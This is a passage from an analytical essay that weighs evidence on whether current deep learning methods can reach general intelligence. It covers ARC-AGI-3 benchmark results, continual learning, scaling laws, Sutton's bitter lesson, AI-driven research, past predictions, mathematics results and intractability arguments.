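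A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% for the level, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a system solved the games but used more actions than a person. According to The Decoder, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since described it as the median among people who completed the level.

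The latest scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | System | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best models at the release of version 2 | under 10% | – |
| November 2025 | Best entry in the year's competition | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 0.37% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
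| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that 7.8% was scandalously low compared with people but scandalously high compared with every earlier model. He added that AI would master version 3 by the end of the year if the trend continued, and by one measure it did so in about two months.

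### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

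OpenAI had noticed the effect in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, though no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose, available to every customer and not designed for the test.

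TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The article is right that one should not compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got in the Standard harness, but its title goes too far. A harness can do the reasoning for a model, as when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a harness that people had tailored to that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge of the games. It lets the model remember its own work, so Astra still worked out the rules itself.

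The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies' models, because every model uses the same simple interface. It also shows that Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down than at playing when it can keep its reasoning. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too. The 99.9% shows what the model can learn within a game when it has a working memory. The recent scores near 100% on the results page probably come from the same kind of harness, because the page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%.

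Astra was also efficient in Chollet's sense. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for the state of each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and says this was wrong for the best models.

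### What Chollet concludes now

When Chollet launched a prize for solving ARC in 2024, he said the AI systems of the time memorised patterns and applied them to new inputs, an approach that fails when there is "any amount of novelty", according to The Decoder's *1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. He also said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success drew everyone into LLMs. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated that remark in October as a criticism of today's industry, but it is a poor guide to what Chollet thinks of today's models.

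Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that by the spring of 2026 Chollet was saying that a rapid rise in scores on version 3 would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose rapidly, and ARC Prize, in a post that Chollet read before publication, calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal, while the real world is not. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which its earlier *ARC-AGI* described as something only humans could do.

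ARC Prize said when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which counts against the suspicion that Chollet is moving the goalposts himself. His definition also gives him a principled reason to hesitate. The test counts the actions a system takes within a game, but not the trillions of words the system read beforehand or any practice its developers gave it on similar games. Chollet's formula puts both of these in the denominator. Doing well on ARC could become another skill that developers produce through training, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the puzzles measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) tests this more precisely by checking whether a model that solves a task has learned its rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks.

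The headline scores also leave out cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. Astra's 99.9% score cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

These are reasons not to call Astra generally intelligent. But its results still count against the claim that deep networks fail as soon as they meet anything new, since each game was new to Astra and it learned them about as quickly as a person would. Chollet's remaining position is closer to the scaling claim. ARC Prize still said in March 2026 that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence", and ARC Prize (2025) treats reasoning systems as a new technology on a par with the invention of LLMs. If so, the success of reasoning systems did not come from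 size alone. That success still counts against the method claim, because these systems are deep networks trained to reduce an error.

### Why a finished model stops learning

Astra may learn a game in a few dozen moves, but its weights do not change during the game. It holds what it has learned in its context, the text and stored reasoning that it can take into account at one time. The next session starts from the same weights and has no record of the game unless somebody saves the notes.

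Developers have extended this kind of memory so that contexts can hold the equivalent of several books, and agents can save notes to files and look them up later. This works well for facts but less well for skills that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down, such as a doctor's ability to recognise a patient who is about to get worse. An employee who had to reread a manual every morning would also be slower than one who had learned the job, and the manual would keep getting longer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for the ability to retain what it learns.

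The main obstacle to training a model continuously while it works is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2, and it lost the first set of sums while learning the second. This happens because all the knowledge in a network shares the same weights, and training adjusts them only to reduce the error on the current examples. If the old sums are no longer among those examples, nothing stops the adjustments from ruining the old answers.

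Mixing old examples with new ones helps, but becomes expensive when the old examples are most of the internet. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). They add a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

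$F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $i$, so the network can change unimportant weights freely but incurs a large penalty for changing important ones. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty. If $\lambda$ is too low, the network forgets the old task, and if it is too high, the network can't learn much that is new.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, argues against LLMs mainly on the grounds that they don't keep learning. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He argued that because it has no goal in the world, no outcome can count as evidence that it was wrong, and that it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Animals learn throughout their lives by acting and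 seeing the consequences, and Sutton expects systems that do the same to overtake LLMs.

Sutton's opinion carried particular weight because supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which he argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks LLMs rely heavily on human knowledge, in the form of human text, so they too will eventually lose to more general methods.

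The objection's point about goals applies more to pre-training than to reinforcement learning, and a model can respond to surprises within a session, as Astra did. But the strongest part of the objection still holds, because a model's weights normally stop changing before anyone uses it, and what it learns after that is normally lost.

Sutton's own research suggests that this isn't a permanent limit of deep networks. He and his colleagues trained networks on thousands of simple image-recognition tasks in succession. With ordinary methods, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The networks had lost their ability to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units, and the modified system was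 still a layered network that learned by reducing an error.

### Attempts at a remedy

More recent work has tried to reduce forgetting in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large set of memory slots and changed only those most relevant to the new facts. The model's score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 11% when it learned new facts this way, compared with 89% when they adjusted all its weights.

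In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues use models' ability to learn well from context. They show a model a worked example and let it answer with the example in view. They then train the same model to answer that way without the example, which in effect moves what was in the context into the weights. The model forgets less because it learns from its own attempts rather than somebody else's text. In their tests, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

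*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) comes closer to what Sutton asks for. Its method continues reinforcement learning while the model works on a single hard problem, so the model's weights change with each attempt. The researchers report new best results on several problems, including a mathematics problem first posed by Paul Erdős. However, they aimed to find one excellent solution, not to make the model better at later tasks.

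None of these experiments comes close to producing a system that works for years and improves as an employee does. A model can retain a few skills learned in succession much more easily than the thousands that a person acquires. A company whose model learns from its users would also have to prevent it from learning their errors or leaking their secrets. Still, the results suggest that forgetting is an engineering problem with partial solutions, all of which are forms of deep learning.

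### How much a child hears

Children are the usual evidence that it is possible to learn language from much less data. The organisers of the BabyLM competition, which challenges people to train language models on roughly as much text as a child might encounter, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is around 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

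The ratio oversimplifies the comparison. Llama 3 learned law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages from its text, and no 13-year-old knows all of that. Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has received more data through the eyes than the largest language models receive in text. However, blind children learn to speak well without visual data.

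A common reply is that evolution did part of the child's training, so pre-training should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection followed by a childhood. A child learning a new word would then be comparable to a trained model given a new word in its context, and the model also needs only one definition. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called pre-training a "crappy" version of evolution for much the same reason.

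One difficulty with this reply is that the human genome is too small to store anything like an internet's worth of facts. It has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 3 model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. Evolution could have stored an efficient way of learning in the genome, along with some inborn wiring, such as the wiring that lets a foal stand within hours of birth. If so, the reply explains why children need so little data, but anyone who makes it must also accept that children learn by a better method than LLMs do. Researchers might still find such a method for an artificial network, and Chollet and Marcus have been asking them to look for one.

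### What researchers expect from scaling

Many AI researchers share these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who answered a question about how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

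The question was only about scaling up current approaches, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers had rejected deep learning itself, though people often cite it that way. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and some respondents may have been thinking of bigger chatbots and others of all machine learning. The respondents were also not a random sample of the field. The survey is still good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academics before most of the results on ARC.

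Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI and a leading figure in deep learning, has since taken a similar position. He told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He thinks current models generalise dramatically worse than people, and compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well. This is Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill acquired through extensive training. Sutskever still expects a system that learns as well as a human within about five to twenty years, and runs a company that is trying to build one.

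Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He gave the lack of continual learning and agents' unreliable use of computers as two of the main reasons, but considered these problems solvable, though difficult. Both men spoke before any model had scored 1% on the third version of ARC, so some of what they said about generalisation may need revising. The scores are no reason to revise their claims about lasting memory, because a model can score 100% on the games without retaining anything from them the next day.

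## The case that present methods do lead to general intelligence

Sutskever and Karpathy both think general intelligence still requires new discoveries, though they don't want to abandon deep learning. Many people who build AI systems are more confident, and expect today's methods to produce general intelligence with more computation and steady refinement. They cite how regularly models have improved with size, the success of general methods in earlier AI, and how much AI research models can already do.

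### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's error falls as developers enlarge the network and its training data. In the best-known example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the results with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

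$L$ is the model's average error per token when it predicts text. $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

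Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training. With the constants they published, its error should be

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The error is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. A perfect predictor would typically give it about 18%.

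These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because the original team had averaged a quantity it should have summed, which one of that team's lead researchers confirmed. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit further. The original constants also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected constants are consistent with the 20 that Chinchilla used.

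| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
| Predicted error for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of it that more size and data could remove | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The correction leaves less room for improvement. With the new constants, training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the computation and lower the error only from 1.97 to 1.89. The typical probability assigned to the right token would rise from about 14% to 15%, and no predictor could get above 16%.

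Even a small drop in error can go with a large gain in ability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about as much computation, but trained on much less text. The corrected formula gives Gopher an error of 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher.

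Nobody could have predicted those seven points from the formula, because it covers only how well a model predicts text and has no term for arithmetic, planning or any other ability. Researchers have looked for similar laws for particular abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went through the existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes tasks on which a model suddenly starts to succeed at a certain size, and others on which models get worse with size before they get better. In the proponents' favour, it also reports that models trained on the same data and with the same error have about the same abilities, even when their designs differ. So a lower error does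 tend to bring more ability, although nobody knows in advance which ability.

Even the predictions of error become less reliable when they are extrapolated far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula did worse as the gap in computation between the small models and the large ones grew. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula whose predictions are mostly more accurate. The practical advice to enlarge the model and its data together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds when the underlying numbers are changed. Companies often ignore it anyway. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, using 20 tokens per parameter is the cheapest way to train a model to a given error, but a smaller model with far more training is cheaper to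 run.

According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus complains that Sam Altman talks about scaling laws as if they were "a property of the universe", when they are empirical observations like Moore's law. He is right, but Moore's law held for decades without being a law of nature, and proponents only need the trend to continue for long enough. Their bigger difficulty is that they must also assume error will fall low enough for general intelligence before further scaling becomes too expensive. The scaling formula doesn't support this assumption. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable law of gravity is a reason to doubt it, though that network was small and trained on only one subject.

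### The bitter lesson

Proponents can also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which describes a pattern Sutton sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, and somebody overtakes them with a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation, and thinks that search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more of it.

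In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes in computer vision.

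This record counts against Marcus's proposal to give machines some built-in knowledge of space and causality. Sutton lists space and objects among the things researchers should stop trying to build in, because the real world is too complicated for any simple account of them. But the record is less one-sided than he suggests. He mentions that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. All his examples come from tasks that are easy to score, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence. Even if some general method always wins in the end, it needn't be the one that companies are using now.

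Sutton doesn't think it will be, because LLMs depend so heavily on human text. In Patel's 2025 interview with him, *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case too, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people become attached to the human knowledge.

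The history of Go partly supports both Sutton and Patel. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 learned first from human games and then by playing itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games and beat that version 100–0. Starting with human games therefore produced a weaker system, as Sutton would expect, but one that could still beat the best human players. Patel's approach might be enough if the goal is to match people rather than build the best possible system. AlphaGo Zero's method is harder to apply in medicine, because a system can't practise on millions of patients.

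Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he now thinks LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is still a low estimate, but it is more favorable to LLMs than "dead end", Patel's summary of his view.

### What counts as a present method

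In 2022, a senior DeepMind executive announced that "the game is over" in the search for AGI, as Marcus recounts in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. The announcement was about Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm. The executive thought the remaining work was mainly a matter of scale.

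The best systems of 2026 combined scale with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, long written reasoning, tools, and software that preserves a model's memory of its work. Proponents can call each addition an ordinary refinement and conclude that present methods are succeeding, while sceptics can call it a new method and conclude that the old ones failed. If both sides choose their labels only after seeing the results, no result can count against either.

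This problem is hard to avoid for the scaling claim, because companies rarely change only the size of a system. The stages of training also depend on each other. Greg Brockman of OpenAI says that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes finds one. If so, nobody can neatly divide the credit between a model's size and its later training.

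The method claim is easier to test, because everyone can agree beforehand on what the core of deep learning is, and reinforcement learning clearly keeps that core. Some systems will be harder to classify. Suppose a network suggests the steps of a proof and a hand-written program rejects the invalid ones. This program is the kind of symbolic component that Marcus recommends. One could remove the program and see how much ability the network keeps, or ask the network to write a replacement for it. A sceptic may still call the whole system a hybrid, but should decide that before the system succeeds.

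With a broad definition of the core, however, refuting the method claim may tell us little about LLMs. If Sutton's agents became generally intelligent, they would probably still be layered networks that learn by reducing an error. The method claim would then be false, even though Sutton would have been right that LLMs were the wrong place to start.

### AI systems that do AI research

Some proponents think it hardly matters whether present methods are missing something, because AI systems will find the missing part themselves. This resembles the reply to Doctorow that machine learning may build the machines that achieve general intelligence, and neither is a defence of deep learning itself. But if these proponents are right, the sceptics' doubts would matter much less in practice.

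AI companies' own figures suggest rapid progress. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on.

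Both companies profit when people think they are close to a breakthrough, and outsiders can't easily check the numbers. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to judge how much of the work Claude leads. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of research, because a researcher may spend a morning deciding on an experiment that takes a few lines to write.

Even if the figures are accurate, a simple calculation shows why research might not go much faster. If AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

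$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $f = 0.26$, the speedup factor can't exceed 1.35 even if Claude finishes its part instantly, because the other 74% takes as long as before. To double the overall speed, AI would have to take over at least half the work. This estimate is rough, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but it fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't shorten that wait.

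Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and compared the agents' work with the original researchers' work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be unusually hard on other people's attempts at their own question. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that none of the tests its agents designed were useful. In both studies, the agents could do the technical work but had poor judgement about what was worth doing, and they would need good judgement to find a missing method.

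### Predictions that have come due

Both sides have made predictions that we can now check.

| Who and when | Prediction or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines would do any work a person can do | Failed |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess programs could not play even at amateur level, and the difficulty was fundamental | Failed: a program beat Dreyfus in 1967, and another beat the world champion in 1997 |
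| Dreyfus, 1972 | Programs built from explicit rules would not acquire common sense | Held: such projects stalled, and learning systems replaced them |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, so training new ones should stop | Failed as advice: the United States still has about 32,000 radiologists |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed: chatbots answered correctly by 2023 |
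| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Image generators could not tell a red cube on a blue cube from the reverse, or draw a horse riding an astronaut | Out of date: current generators can draw both |
| Marcus, March 2024 | The year would bring no massive advance and no reliable cure for made-up answers | Mostly held, though the first reasoning models appeared that autumn |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI would be smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and within two years | Failed: in April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on games that untrained people can solve |
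| Terence Tao, November 2024 | The hardest problems in the FrontierMath test would resist AI for at least several years | Failed: a model had solved even harder ones by September 2026 |

People remember dramatic mistakes better than dull successes, so a table like this is not a fair sample. Some of the entries are also debatable. Dreyfus later said he had described only the chess programs of his time. Marcus was reporting failures he considered typical, and wrote in the same article that machines might someday be as smart as people. His broader estimate was that human-level AI was probably decades away, and that much time hasn't passed yet.

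LeCun can't make the same defence, because he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn about the table. He thought that no text explains something so obvious. Later models also answer correctly about a cup on a tray or a hat on a suitcase, so they aren't just repeating transcripts of the interview. LeCun had underestimated how much physical knowledge a network can pick up from text. His larger claim, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be right, but the table example no longer supports it.

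Sceptics have often been wrong about particular things they said machines couldn't do, and proponents about the year by which they said machines would do everything. Given both records, a new list of impossible tasks deserves little weight, and so does a new date for AGI. Marcus's 2022 article also warned that investment would dry up unless developers solved the problem of unreliability. He seems to have misjudged investors more than the technology, since developers have only partly solved that problem and investment has still grown enormously.

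### Results in mathematics

Tao's prediction failed by a particularly wide margin. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025, Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems, and the best score at the time was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the fourth tier to 43, but these changes can't explain most of the rise.

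Companies have also claimed results on questions that, unlike FrontierMath problems, had no known answer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Mondaq's *Special Edition* notes that the proof still had to pass peer review. Whether the equations can break down is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, along with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

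Machine verification means that a program has checked every step of the proof against the rules of logic. This leaves very little room for mistakes in the reasoning, provided the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembles it. Mathematicians will want to confirm this, and the Clay Institute normally waits two years after publication before considering a prize.

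If either proof holds up, it will be hard to argue that these systems can only repeat what people have written. But mathematics is also the subject that suits present methods best. A program can check a proof without human help, so a model can practise on an unlimited supply of problems and get reliable rewards. Sutton told Patel that he regards mathematics as a special case because working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. According to VentureBeat, human researchers also set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the November results, and they still have to make sense of what the machines found.

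### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, before any of these announcements, argues that current LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. In their view, a machine needn't be free of error or good at everything, since no person is, and it doesn't have to work like a human brain or have a human body.

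Chen and colleagues rank the evidence by how demanding it is. Johnson's account of the comment for the University of California describes three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at mathematical olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. Chen and colleagues say that LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

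Company leaders gave much less argument for their September announcements. Earlier in 2026, Brockman had still put himself at "70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that when Jensen Huang first said AGI had arrived, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was no chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. By most definitions of AGI, he was therefore denying that it had arrived.

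Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with intelligence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a machine's good answer doesn't show that the machine has the abilities a person would need to give the same answer.

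The pigeons are a good warning, but we know they lacked flexible reasoning because they would fail as soon as the task changed. The difference in process therefore shows up in behaviour if the tests are broad enough. In an example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, LLMs and people often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But where the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers. This is a weakness, since anyone working on something unfamiliar needs to know when they might be wrong.

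Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast based on what earlier systems could do. They also dismiss LLMs' proofs of open problems. They argue that the models recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. This accurately described the results they had in mind, but many mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, so the second objection will fail if the November proof is correct.

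Chen and colleagues also argue that because we can't look inside other people's heads, we judge their understanding by what they say and do, and that we should treat machines the same way. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin objects that when we judge a person, we also know that they are human and have a brain that works much like ours. He compares this to shopping for apples, where a glance is normally enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make imitations. He is right that what we know about an object's origin should affect how much we conclude from its appearance. But this is a reason to examine the apple more thoroughly, for example by cutting it open, rather than to assume it is fake.

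LLMs have strengths and weaknesses that rarely go together in a person. One weakness is the amount of data they need, which Chen and colleagues address by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to master the game and the other took one. This is a good answer to the complaint that LLMs learn slowly, but not to the complaint that a finished model no longer learns in any lasting way. A chess master who forgot every new game overnight would have a serious disability. Chen and colleagues also accept that LLMs don't form goals of their own, and compare them to the oracle at Delphi, imagined as a source of correct answers that speaks only when asked a question. Such an oracle would be intelligent in one sense, but it could not do the work of an employee who notices a problem that nobody has asked about.

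For reasons like these, *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and it means that the comment's argument doesn't justify the certainty of its title.

If Chen and colleagues were right, the method claim would already be false, though the scaling claim might still hold, because size alone did not produce these models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues avoid this conclusion by using an older definition of general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals reliably across a wide range of environments. By that definition, proving great theorems on request is not enough to show that a machine is generally intelligent, because it must also be able to act without being asked.

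## Claimed proofs that machines cannot reach general intelligence

A valid proof that machines cannot be generally intelligent would make test results irrelevant. Several researchers say they have one, or something close to it. They defend the computability claim, which can mean that no program could be generally intelligent or, more weakly, that such a program may exist but nobody could feasibly produce it.

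### A learning problem that nobody could solve in time

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must be possible. But they claim to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$. The problem is intractable if every method takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power, such as $2^n$. For an input of size 100, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. A computer running a billion steps per second would finish the first number of steps almost instantly, but would need about 40 trillion years for the second.

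Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Drawing up a large timetable without clashes, for example, is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no tractable method solves NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has perfect data and may use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that satisfies

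$$\Pr_{s}\,[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

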